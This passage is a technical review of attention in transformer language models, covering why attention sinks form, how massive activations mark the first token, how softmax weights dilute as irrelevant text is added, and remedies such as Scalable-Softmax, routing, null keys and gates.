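Ran-Milo notes that the proof needs only two properties, neither specific to the exponential function: the total weight never falls below some positive constant, and adding a key never raises the weight of an existing one. Entmax has both, so it still needs a sink even though it can give some keys a weight of exactly zero. Miller's formula lacks the first property, because its total can approach zero.

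Ran-Milo trained models on texts of 16 tokens until no error in a batch exceeded 0.01. The single-layer softmax model put almost all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger, and this hardly varied across 1,000 test texts. The rectified model was about as accurate but put almost no weight on the first token. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads, every head had a sink. In one with four layers of four heads, at least one head had no sink, as Theorem 2 allows. The rectified models formed no sinks at either size.

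The theorems are narrower than the title suggests. They cover attention layers without the feedforward parts and residual connections of a real transformer, although the larger models in the experiments did have residual connections. They show that a sink is unavoidable below some level of error but don't give that level, so they can't be used to predict whether a particular trained model will have a sink. They also assume that the correct output is exactly zero, whereas a language model might do well enough with a small leftover update that later layers tolerate or cancel. Ran-Milo expects the argument to cover retrieval tasks like that of the apostrophe head, but leaves open exactly which tasks require a sink.

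Within these limits, the result implies that if a model needs to output nothing, trying to remove its sink while keeping softmax, for example by penalising attention to the first token, will make it do the task worse or form a sink somewhere else.

### How the first token becomes the sink

The proof does not explain how a language model detects the first token, which can be any word. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the process in the Llama and Qwen model families. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer multiplies its vector by a fixed matrix. In the early layers, this steers the vector in a particular direction. One or two early feedforward parts then amplify that direction and write values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual into a few entries of the residual stream. Researchers call these values massive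 activations. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary produce them when they come first in a text.

The model rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the attention heads use it. The first token's vector has a few huge entries, so rescaling shrinks the rest to almost nothing. The rescaled vector is therefore nearly the same in every text, and so is the key each head computes from it. In heads with sinks, other tokens' queries lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys, which gives it a reliably high score. Full stops and line breaks sometimes become sinks in the same way.

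This might suggest that massive activations cause sinks. Sun and colleagues tested the idea by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. In their standard model, 46 per cent of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 3,818. Three changes to the rescaling steps reduced the largest activation without removing the sinks:

| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
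|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling after each layer part | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra rescaling, with inputs rescaled only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function in place of rescaling | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Massive activations are therefore the usual way models mark the first token, but not the only one. Key size had a larger effect on sinks. With 8 entries per key instead of 128, only 4 per cent of heads had a sink, though perplexity also rose from 10.1 to 11.3. Sun and colleagues argue that a short key has too few entries to separate the sink from ordinary tokens.

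Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, look for the origin one step earlier. A head's output at a later position averages the values of several tokens, which evens out their differences, while its output at the first position is a single token's value. Across many random texts, the entries of the first output therefore vary much more than those of later ones. In Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues followed this difference into the first layer's feedforward part, where it activates a few unusually sensitive neurons that produce the massive activations.

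Li and colleagues also created sinks at other positions. When they changed the mask in Llama 2 so that a token at index 10 could attend only to itself, that token became a sink. It also became a sink when they left the mask alone but amplified the difference between the token's output and the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink, so the output's length alone was not responsible. These interventions are good evidence about what makes a token a sink in Llama 2, but they do not show why the model's heads use one. Li and colleagues describe their account as complementary to the no-op explanation.

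Li and colleagues also trained 152-million-parameter models in which every head's output is rescaled to a standard size before being passed on. The weights still sum to one, yet the sinks largely disappeared, and validation loss fell from 2.78 to 2.74, averaged over four runs. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to more even variance. But the rescaling also prevents a head from using a sink as a no-op, since a short output becomes as long as any other. The models thus predicted text better without the usual way of silencing a head. This suggests that small language models can manage without outputting zero, at least as measured by average loss. It doesn't contradict Ran-Milo's theorem, which concerns models that must output zero. Li and colleagues have not tried the change on larger models.

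Training may also favour sinks when the task does not call for them. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analyse a simplified head in which the scores and the values are free numbers that training adjusts together. Let $u_j$ measure how far value $j$ points in the direction that lowers the loss, and $a_j$ be its weight. Up to a common factor, gradient descent in small steps changes them as follows:

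$$\frac{ds_j}{dt} \propto a_j \Big( u_j - \sum_l a_l u_l \Big), \qquad \frac{du_j}{dt} \propto a_j$$

Training raises a key's score if its value is more helpful than the weighted average. The higher weight then sends more of the training signal to that value, which makes it more helpful still. For a standard classification loss, Varre and colleagues prove that the best-placed key eventually gets all the weight, even though spreading the weight evenly could give the same output. With a squared-error loss, the concentration is only partial. In their simulations, sigmoid and rectified weights without normalisation did not concentrate like this, because the change in a key's score does not depend on how its value compares with an average across keys.

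Varre and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers to complete a pair of tokens that had occurred earlier in a random sequence. Models whose attention weights had to be positive and sum to one formed more sinks than models without that constraint. They also compared two existing 7-billion-parameter language models, trained alike except for the attention function. The softmax model concentrated its attention on single tokens much more than the sigmoid model did.

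This explains sharp attention better than it explains sinks. In the simplified head, the value vector of the token that comes to receive the most attention grows, whereas a sink's value vector in Llama 3 is unusually short. The analysis also assumes that the direction in which value vectors should move stays fixed throughout training. At most, it explains why a model's default attention goes to one token instead of being spread over several.

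### Limits on mixing, local context and broadcasting

Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks produce approximate no-ops, but argue that their purpose is to limit mixing across the whole network. Attention averages tokens' vectors, and a deep model repeats this dozens of times. Too much averaging makes the vectors so similar that the model can no longer tell the tokens apart, a problem they call over-mixing. They derive an upper bound on how much a small change to one token can affect another token in the final layer. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path through the layers from one token to the other, then adds up the results for all paths. A head that gives most of its weight to the first token leaves little for the other paths, so changes spread less.

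One test of whether the sink limits mixing between tokens changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as *greatest* to *best*, and measured the effect on the model's internal vectors. The effect stayed fairly contained with the beginning-of-sequence token in place, but when that token was removed, it spread much further and the attention weights became more even. This shows that the sink limits mixing in the trained model. It is weaker evidence that sinks form because they limit mixing, since removing a token that Gemma has learned to rely on also disturbs the model in other ways.

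The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama 3.1 figures fit the prediction about size, but Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found a clear increase with size in only one, Pythia. Barbero and colleagues tested the prediction about length by training 120-million-parameter models on texts of different lengths. They found almost no sinks with texts of 128 tokens and many more with longer texts.

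The 7-billion-parameter runs of Sun and colleagues do not show this trend. When training texts were at most 256 tokens long, 42 per cent of heads had a sink. When the limit was 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, 46 per cent did. Both results could be right if the increase happens mainly at very short lengths, and Barbero and colleagues do report that it levels off. In that case, the length of training texts would make little difference to sinks in modern models, which train on texts of thousands of tokens.

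In the runs by Sun et al., how common sinks were depended on the shortest context used in training rather than the longest. When they computed the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, so that the model was never trained to predict a token from a short context, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 13 per cent, with no change in perplexity. When they computed it only from position 2,048 onwards, the share was about 1 per cent, though perplexity rose to 10.6. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens and ignore distant ones.

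The reference-key formula makes this conclusion doubtful. A sink multiplies the weights of all other tokens by the same factor, so any preference for near tokens over distant ones has to come from the scores. Another explanation is that a head with a long context can output almost nothing without a sink by spreading its weight evenly, since many unrelated values largely cancel. A head with only a few tokens needs a sink because less cancels, so a model that trains only at late positions could do without one. Nobody seems to have tested this, but one could measure the norm of the heads' outputs in Sun's models when their weights are spread out.

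Sun and colleagues also found support for the no-op account by adding a gate, a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output. Only 4 to 6 per cent of heads had a sink when the gate depended on the token's current vector, compared with about 42 per cent when the gate was the same for every token. Sinks therefore seem to act as a switch that responds to the context, and they largely disappear when a gate provides that switch.

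Fesser and colleagues distinguish no-op sinks from what they call broadcast sinks, which have values of ordinary length. If most tokens attend to a broadcast sink, those tokens all receive roughly the same vector. The attention weights look the same for both kinds of sink, but the values and outputs differ.

They first showed with small artificial tasks that training can produce either one. In one task, a head had to output zero for tokens with a certain feature and copy the others, and it formed a sink with a value vector close to zero. In another, a two-layer model had to add a transformed copy of one chosen token to every position. It concentrated attention on that token, whose value vector was as long as those of the other tokens.

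Both no-op and broadcast sinks also appear in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The no-op sinks are in the early and middle layers, and their values are less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. The broadcast sinks are in the deeper layers, where their values have normal lengths and all tokens receive nearly the same update. Setting the no-op sinks' values to zero hardly changed the model's final patch vectors, but giving these sinks an ordinary value, or blocking attention to them, disrupted the vectors. Setting the broadcast sinks' values to zero had a large effect.

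When Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcast sink's value with the sink value from a different image, the patch vectors changed much less than when they inserted an ordinary value. The broadcast in these heads therefore carries little information about the image. It works more like a bias, a constant that the head adds when it has nothing more specific to add, so the head still produces output while ignoring its context.

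We don't know how common broadcast sinks are in language models. Their causal mask makes the first token special, and that token's value vector is usually short. Fesser and colleagues' vision models have no such mask. The same test would work in a language model by setting the sink's value vector to zero in one head at a time, leaving the attention weights unchanged, and checking whether the predictions change. If they do, that head's attention to the first token was contributing to them.

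## What happens as irrelevant text is added

Suppose a head compares a query with $N$ keys, only one of which is relevant. The relevant key scores $D$ higher than the other $N-1$, which all have the same score. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the relevant key's exponential gives its weight:

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-D}}$$

Each irrelevant key adds $e^{-D}$ to the denominator. If $D$ is 8, that is about 0.0003, so one more irrelevant key makes no noticeable difference, but thousands of them do:

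| Keys in the text | Weight of the relevant key |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 |

The weight falls to a half when $N$ is about $e^D$, or 3,000 keys in this example. In a text ten times as long, $D$ would have to be higher by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) for the relevant key to keep its weight. The formula for a score does not contain $N$, so $D$ rises only if the head's queries or keys change.

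In real text, irrelevant keys have different scores, and those that score highest each take the most weight. Ten keys that score 2 below the relevant key together add 1.35 times as much to the denominator as that key does, about the same as 4,000 keys that score 8 below it. A relevant key can therefore lose weight to many poor matches or to a few good ones.

If the scores follow a bell curve of fixed width, the number of keys that share most of the weight grows in proportion to the length of the text. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for this number in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*. With a standard deviation of 2, the highest-scoring 36 per cent of keys hold 95 per cent of the weight. With a standard deviation of 4, the highest-scoring 0.9 per cent do, which is still about 900 keys in a text of 100,000 tokens. The scores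 they measured in a real model had more extreme values than a bell curve.

### Why the weights must eventually spread out

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a softmax head with bounded scores cannot stay focused on one key as a text grows without limit. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. A key gets the most weight when it has the highest score and all the others have the lowest, and the dilution formula with $D = \delta$ gives that weight. Even this maximum weight tends to zero as $N$ grows. They call the effect dispersion.

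Their theorem shows that the scores in a transformer are bounded. A finite vocabulary has finitely many embeddings, so the vectors start out in a bounded region. Feedforward parts are continuous functions, which map that region to another bounded one. Attention outputs are weighted averages of the values, so they stay within the values' convex hull. After any fixed number of layers, the queries and keys therefore have bounds that do not depend on the length of the text, and so do their dot products.

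Dispersion also occurs with functions other than the exponential. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) shows that any smooth, positive function of the scores gives weights of order $1/N$ if the head divides by the sum, the scores are bounded and the function does not depend on $N$. The result does not cover weights of exactly zero, which the section on sparse and rectified weights discusses.

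How soon a head disperses depends on $\delta$, the spread between its highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through Google's Gemma models and found an average spread of 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter version and 5.8 in the 7-billion one. A head with a spread of 5.7 can give a single key at most 7 per cent of its weight at 4,000 tokens, and 0.3 per cent at 100,000. But the widest spread was 32.7 in the larger model and 14.8 in the smaller one, and even a spread of 14.8 would allow a single key about 72 per cent of the weight at a million tokens. The theorem therefore guarantees that attention eventually disperses, but it does not rule out sharp attention at the lengths people use.

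Veličković and colleagues also trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It put nearly all its weight on the right item at those sizes, but as they kept doubling the set size at test time, the weights became almost even. A head could avoid this by giving all its weight to the highest-scoring item, however small its lead. They warn that doing so in a trained model lowers accuracy, because in large sets the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

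### Making the scores grow with the text

A milder remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with $N$, so that they are no longer bounded. Ken Nakanishi, who later proposed screening, introduced a version called Scalable-Softmax in 2025. It multiplies every score by $s \ln N$, where $s$ is a number that each head learns. Since $e^{-sD\ln N} = N^{-sD}$, the relevant key's weight becomes

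$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)\,N^{-sD}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + N^{\,1 - sD}}$$

The weight rises towards one as the text grows if $sD$ is greater than 1, and still falls to zero if $sD$ is less than 1, though more slowly than with standard softmax. With $s = 0.43$, a key that leads by 3 has a weight of about 0.94 among 10,000 keys and 0.98 among a million. For a key that leads by 2, the weight falls from about 0.22 to 0.13. Scalable-Softmax therefore sets a minimum lead, $1/s$, above which a match keeps most of the weight in a text of any length.

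*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the factor multiplying the attention scores should grow as $\ln N$ in a simplified model where every token is equally similar to every other. If the factor is too small, each token averages over the whole text and the tokens' vectors move towards one another. If it is too large, each token attends only to itself, so attention no longer carries information between tokens.

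Other assumptions give other rates. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by counting competitors. Let $N(t)$ be the number of keys that score within $t$ of the best one, including the best one itself. The critical factor is

$$\Lambda = \max_{t > 0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

Multiplying the scores by much less than $\Lambda$ leaves the top two keys with almost equal weights, while multiplying by much more gives the best key almost all the weight. If every other key scores $D$ below the best one, then $\Lambda = (\ln N)/D$, which is the logarithmic rule. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the best score and the average widens as $N$ grows, so the factor needs to grow only with $\sqrt{\ln N}$.

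The gap can also shrink. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models keys as random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The more keys there are, the more of them lie close to the query, so the factor has to grow as $N^{2/(d-1)}$. For a text a thousand times as long, the factor must be only 1.2 times as large if the keys have 64 dimensions, but 32 times as large if they all lie on a four-dimensional surface. The right rate therefore depends on how the keys are arranged, which differs between heads and texts.

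Hayase and Karakida's experiments support the same conclusion. They tested Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model from Alibaba, on texts longer than the 8,192 tokens it was trained on. Perplexity was lowest when the factor grew with $\ln N$ raised to a power of 2 to 2.5. They also repeated an experiment that had motivated Scalable-Softmax, in which a small model learns a separate factor for each text length. The learned factors grew with $\ln N$ to the power of 0.4 or 0.5. Nakanishi had fitted a logarithm plus a constant, while Hayase and Karakida left out the constant. A logarithm plus a positive constant can look like a lower power of the logarithm, so these two results conflict less than they seem to.

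Any factor that scales up the scores magnifies a distractor's lead as well as the relevant key's. If a distractor scores 1 higher than the relevant key, the relevant key gets 27 per cent of the weight they share. Doubling the scores reduces this to 12 per cent. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) separates the gradual growth of the denominator from the case where a single distractor outscores the evidence, and also warns that sharpening attention can make a head put most of its weight on the distractor.

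### Finding one document in a million tokens

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured dilution in BlockSearch, a version of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B fine-tuned to search a collection of documents. The prompt contains the whole collection, with a random four-digit code on each document, followed by a query. The model has to produce the code of the document that answers the query.

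In BlockSearch, documents cannot attend to one another, but the query attends to all of them. Position numbers restart with each document, and the query always begins at position 300. Adding documents therefore does not move the relevant one further from the query, so distance cannot be the cause of any decline.

Gollapudi and colleagues trained BlockSearch on collections of 256 documents. They tested it on collections of up to 10,000 documents, or about 950,000 tokens, from MS MARCO, a set of web search queries and passages. For comparison, they trained a dense retriever from the same Qwen model on the same data. The retriever turns the query and each document into separate vectors and returns the document whose vector best matches the query's. It doesn't divide weight among the documents, so adding more cannot dilute any document's score.

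The table gives recall, the percentage of 400 queries for which the first answer was right. It also gives measurements from BlockSearch's layer 19, where the model begins to determine the first digit of its answer. The share is the length of the vector the relevant document contributes, divided by the length of the attention layer's whole output.

| Documents | BlockSearch recall | Dense retriever recall | Relevant document's share of output | Length of output |
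|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 0.91 | 47.5 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 0.74 | 45.4 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 0.19 | 43.0 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 38.5 | 0.06 | 36.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 0.01 | 30.3 |

The relevant document's share of the output's length fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the share from other documents rose from 0.28 to 0.87. (The shares do not add up to one because the contributions point in different directions.) The output shrank by only 36 per cent, so the layer still made a large update to the residual stream, but with material from the wrong documents. The updates for different queries also became more alike, though the model did not default to a single answer. With 10,000 documents, it gave 78 different codes for 100 queries.

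The dense retriever's recall also fell, from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent, so much of the decline on MS MARCO isn't due to softmax. The larger collections are harder to search because they contain more near matches per query. The full collection of 10,000 documents has 24 for each query, chosen by another model for their similarity to it. The smaller collections keep all 400 relevant documents and a random selection of the rest, so a collection of 500 has on average one near match for every four queries. Going from 500 to 10,000 documents multiplies the collection by 20 and the near matches by 96.

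HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on two documents, better separates the effects of difficulty and dilution. The dense retriever's recall on HotpotQA fell only from 99.0 to 79.5 per cent, while BlockSearch's fell from 97.0 to 0.5 per cent.

Gollapudi and colleagues found the same collapse in a second small model, SmolLM2-360M, where the relevant document's share at the corresponding layer fell from 0.64 to less than 0.01. They also tested Google's commercial model Gemini-3-flash, without training it for the task, and its recall on MS MARCO fell from 95.0 to 16.2 per cent. They present this as further evidence of the same decline, but the growing difficulty of the search could explain nearly all of the fall, because Gemini's recall was never more than 4 points below the dense retriever's.

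### Three repairs

Gollapudi and colleagues tried three variants of BlockSearch. The first has a null key in each layer, and the second uses Scalable-Softmax. The third, which they call routing, ranks the documents by their scores at layer 16 and lets only the top 256 take part in attention from layer 17 onwards. The table gives recall with the largest collections, which have 10,000 documents, or 8,607 for Natural Questions.

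| Model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| With a null key | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| With Scalable-Softmax | 30.3 | 16.5 | 56.8 |
| With routing | 34.6 | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| With Scalable-Softmax and routing | 34.3 | 20.5 | 72.5 |
| Dense retriever | 39.6 | 20.2 | 79.5 |

The paper's text gives slightly different MS MARCO figures for Scalable-Softmax (17.8) and for the combination (20.0).

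The null key barely helped because, as the previous section showed, it multiplies a head's whole output by one factor. This shrinks every document's contribution by the same proportion. With 10,000 documents, the relevant one had about 0.2 per cent of the weight in the heads that do the searching, and the null key did not increase its contribution relative to the others. A null key is useful when a head should output nothing, but every query in these tests had a relevant document in the collection.

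During training, Gollapudi and colleagues raised the null key's score with the logarithm of a simulated collection size. They switched the key off during testing, so it could affect the results only through what the rest of the model had learned. To check whether this mattered, they switched it back on, and recall on MS MARCO rose from 2.5 to 2.8 per cent.

Scalable-Softmax changes the proportions by widening the gaps between scores. It raised the relevant document's weight about elevenfold, but only to 2 per cent. Routing removes most of the competing documents. It also returns the number of documents the later layers process to 256, as in training, so its success does not show that competition alone was the problem.

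LIMIT tests retrieval from a collection of short biographies, using questions such as "Who likes Joshua trees?" With 10,000 biographies, the combination of Scalable-Softmax and routing found a correct document for 13.5 per cent of queries, compared with 2.9 per cent for the dense retriever. The combination had reached 50.1 per cent with only 46 biographies, so the two changes slowed the decline but did not stop it.

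### The scores fail too

Measurements of individual heads by Gollapudi and colleagues show that softmax dilution can't fully explain the collapse, although they name it as the main cause. For each head, they ranked the documents by their highest-scoring token. Normalising cannot change this ranking, so a head whose attention was only diluted would still rank the relevant document first.

With 500 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 ranked the relevant document first for 98 per cent of queries. The figure fell to 51 per cent with 2,500 documents, 33 per cent with 5,000 and 8 per cent with 10,000. In the middle of the range, some heads still ranked the relevant document first when the model failed to report it, which fits the dilution account. With 10,000 documents, the heads mostly failed to rank it first, and no layer did better than 14 per cent.

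In the six heads of layer 19 that do the searching, the relevant document's weight fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, and its odds against all the other documents together fell by a factor of about 2,800. Roughly a factor of 20 comes from having 20 times as many documents, which by itself would have left a weight of about 0.2. The remaining factor of 140 comes from the relevant document's scores falling relative to the others'.

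The near matches probably contribute to this, but they cannot directly explain why the relevant document's highest score fell from 25.3 to 13.9. The document's keys hardly change with the size of the collection, since it cannot attend to other documents. Only its code changes, and Gollapudi and colleagues found that this moved the highest score by at most 0.17. The query vector must therefore have changed. By layer 19 it contains information that earlier layers took from the collection, and attention is diluted in those layers too.

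Dilution in one layer may thus distort the scores in the next, in which case normalisation would be responsible for more than the factor of 20. The model's unfamiliarity with large collections could also have distorted them. One could distinguish these explanations by taking the query vector that layer 19 computes with 500 documents and using it to search 10,000. If the relevant document ranked first again, the problem would be the query rather than the added documents.

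The success of routing suggests that the damage up to layer 16 is limited. Even with 10,000 documents, the ranking at that layer kept the relevant document in the top 256 for 96 per cent of queries. The scores still contained much information about relevance, although not enough to pick out a single document.

### Distractors that resemble the evidence

BlockSearch has to handle far more documents than it was trained on. Ordinary language models often have irrelevant text in their prompts too, and dilution is one possible reason they then give wrong answers. To test whether dilution is the cause, researchers have to vary the length of the irrelevant text separately from how closely it resembles the evidence.

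In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 96 and 100 per cent up to 32,000 tokens when the added text was neutral (random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence). When the added text instead consisted of sentences of the same form about various nouns, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent at lengths of 8,000 tokens and more.

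Dilution is compatible with both results. For 32,000 irrelevant tokens to take less than a tenth of the weight, the relevant token has to score about 12.6 higher, which is within the range of the widest score spreads in Gemma. Irrelevant sentences of the same form as the relevant one have keys much more like its key, so it takes far fewer of them to draw the same share of the weight.

But most of the harm came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, all five models Liu tested were at least 97 per cent accurate without such a sentence, and between 25 and 52 per cent accurate with one or more. As Liu describes the task, nothing marks which code is right, so even a perfect reader could only guess, and these errors do not show that attention failed. Sentences that shared only the form had little effect at these lengths. Their effect in longer texts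 is unknown because those texts always contained a contradictory code.

Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received in the eight heads that focus on it most. This attention accounted for 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in the loss, compared with 2 to 8 per cent for the logarithm of the length, but only 2 to 10 per cent in texts without contradictions. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention weight on the evidence fell to about 0.35, roughly half its usual value, and then rose steeply. The model can apparently tolerate moderate dilution. Liu did not change the attention weights directly, so the correlation does not establish that low attention caused the errors.

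Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, used distractors that do not contradict the evidence. They filled a prompt with passages, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied the other passages while keeping the prompt's length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens. Hard distractors were Wikipedia passages on the question's topic, and a language model had checked that they did not contain the answer. The rest was filler or random passages.

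The first few hard distractors did most of the damage. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, replacing 10 per cent of the filler caused 58 per cent of the total loss of accuracy that replacing all of it caused. The dilution formula predicts such a curve. Let $T$ be the number of distractor tokens, $p$ the hard proportion, and $D_h$ and $D_e$ the leads of the relevant passage over hard and easy text. Leaving out the question and instructions, its weight is roughly

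$$a(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,T e^{-D_e} + p\,T e^{-D_h}}$$

If $D_e$ is 4 more than $D_h$, each hard token gets as much weight as 55 easy ones. In a long text, making 10 per cent of the distractors hard therefore reduces the relevant passage's weight by 84 per cent, and making the other 90 per cent hard can only reduce the remaining 16 per cent. For the same reason, filtering out some of the hard distractors helps little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering improved accuracy mainly by shortening the text, unless it removed almost all the hard distractors.

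This fits competition in the softmax well, but a topical passage can also mislead a model through its content. If a head scored each key independently, distractors wouldn't reduce the weight on the relevant passage, but the head would still attend to any distractor whose key matched the query well. Removing the requirement that attention weights sum to one would therefore help more reliably with many poor matches than with a few good ones.

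### Length without competition

If competition for weight were the only problem, masking the irrelevant tokens from attention would solve it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question and inserted up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between them. In one condition, they masked all the inserted tokens, so the softmax ran over exactly the same tokens as in the short problem and only the distance between the evidence and the question was greater.

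Accuracy still fell. The table gives the percentage of right answers for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on sums of variables, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval):

| Task | Llama, short | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, short | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
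| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The inserted tokens were masked, so they cannot have caused these losses by diluting attention. The models also seem able to find the evidence in long prompts. When essays replaced the masked tokens, Llama could recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24.2 per cent lower than on the short versions.

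Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, but masking may hurt it too. Llama's HumanEval score fell by 50 points with masked tokens and by 19.4 with the same number of visible spaces. A masked prompt contains a gap of thousands of positions, which a model never encounters in training.

Liu tested this directly by masking the neutral text in the secret-code task. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 52 per cent of the questions correctly with the text masked and 98 per cent with it visible. The evidence was equally far away both times, so distance alone was not enough to cause the loss, and the visible text added competition without doing any harm. In this task, at least, we can infer little about the effect of length from the effect of masking.

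Liu could not settle the matter for reasoning. At 4,096 tokens, the same model's accuracy on MMLU was 59.1 per cent without added text, 57.5 with visible neutral text, 53.9 with masked text and 36.0 with visible spaces. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU at greater lengths, where the losses from masking were largest. The result for spaces also makes another of Du and colleagues' findings harder to interpret. When they put the evidence right next to the question, with up to 30,000 spaces before both, accuracy still fell by as much as 20 per cent. Distance between the evidence and the question cannot explain that drop, but long runs of spaces seem unusually harmful, so it is not clear that ordinary text would have the same effect.

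### Positions and training

Position encoding can cause failures that resemble dilution. Most current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score of a matching pair changes with the distance between the query and the key. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* points out that at distances a model has rarely trained on, a good match may score too low, or two distant positions may produce similar scores. Position encoding can thus reduce a relevant key's lead even if no competitor is added. Added text can also cause failures without a change in distance, since BlockSearch's recall collapsed as text was added although the relevant document stayed where it was relative to the query.

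Du and colleagues attribute the losses in their masked condition to a positional bias that models acquire in training. They also tested commercial models, though only with visible spaces, because masking requires access to a model's internals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on the sums of variables with 30,000 spaces, and Gemini's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 6 points. As far as outsiders know, these models have a softmax constraint too, so their robustness suggests that training can prevent much of the damage at this length. It did not do so in every case, since Claude lost 68 points on MMLU.

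Shortening the prompt can also improve accuracy, without any change to attention. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant part of a long prompt and then solve the problem from the copy alone. On GSM8K problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised its accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent.

Training also affects where the weight goes. *FocuSFT* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a language model on long texts. Standard fine-tuning put 13.5 per cent of the attention on the content of the context, while a method designed to counter dilution put 41.4 per cent there, although the weights still had to sum to one. However, *FocuSFT* includes weight lost to sinks and favoured positions in dilution, as well as weight lost to irrelevant keys. A sink with a short value vector can harmlessly take most of a head's weight, so a larger share for content helps only in heads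 that had relevant content to attend to.

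## Null keys and gates: letting a head output nothing while keeping softmax

An attention sink lets a softmax head output almost nothing, but the model has to learn the sink during training, often with massive activations as a side effect. Since 2023, several groups have built an equivalent function into the head while keeping the softmax.

The table compares their designs. The second column gives the factor by which each design multiplies the value $v_j$, in place of the ordinary softmax weight $a_{ij}$.

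| Design | Multiplier of $v_j$ | What it changes | Can it reject one key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One added to the denominator | $e^{s_{ij}} / (1 + \sum_l e^{s_{il}})$ | All weights by the same factor, and so their total | No |
| Learned null key | $e^{s_{ij}} / (e^{b} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}})$ | All weights by the same factor, and so their total | No |
| Learned sink token | As for the null key, with the token's score as $b$ | The weights on the text, but the token's own value enters the output | No |
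| Clipped softmax | $\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,a_{ij}+\gamma,\ 0,\ 1\big)$ | Each weight separately, and so their total | Yes |
| Output gate | $g_i\, a_{ij}$ | Only the output | No |
| Value gate | $g_j\, a_{ij}$ | Only the values | Almost, but for every query alike |
| Affine scaling | $\alpha_i\, a_{ij} + \beta_i$ | All weights by one formula | No |

### Null keys and sink tokens

Miller's extra 1 is equivalent to a null key with a score of 0, so training can control how much the head outputs by raising or lowering the overall level of the scores. A head that seldom finds a match can learn queries and keys that generally score low, so a fixed threshold of 0 is less restrictive than it looks.

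In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, each head learns its own threshold. The 1 in the softmax denominator becomes $e^b$, where $b$ is a single number per head. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites Miller's essay. For scores of 2, 0 and 0, raising $b$ from 0 to 2 lowers the total weight from 0.90 to 0.56, so the head outputs less for the same match. Bae and colleagues object that $b$ is the same for every query and every text, whereas an ordinary sink's score depends on the query. The total weight can still vary between queries, because it also depends on the other keys' scores.

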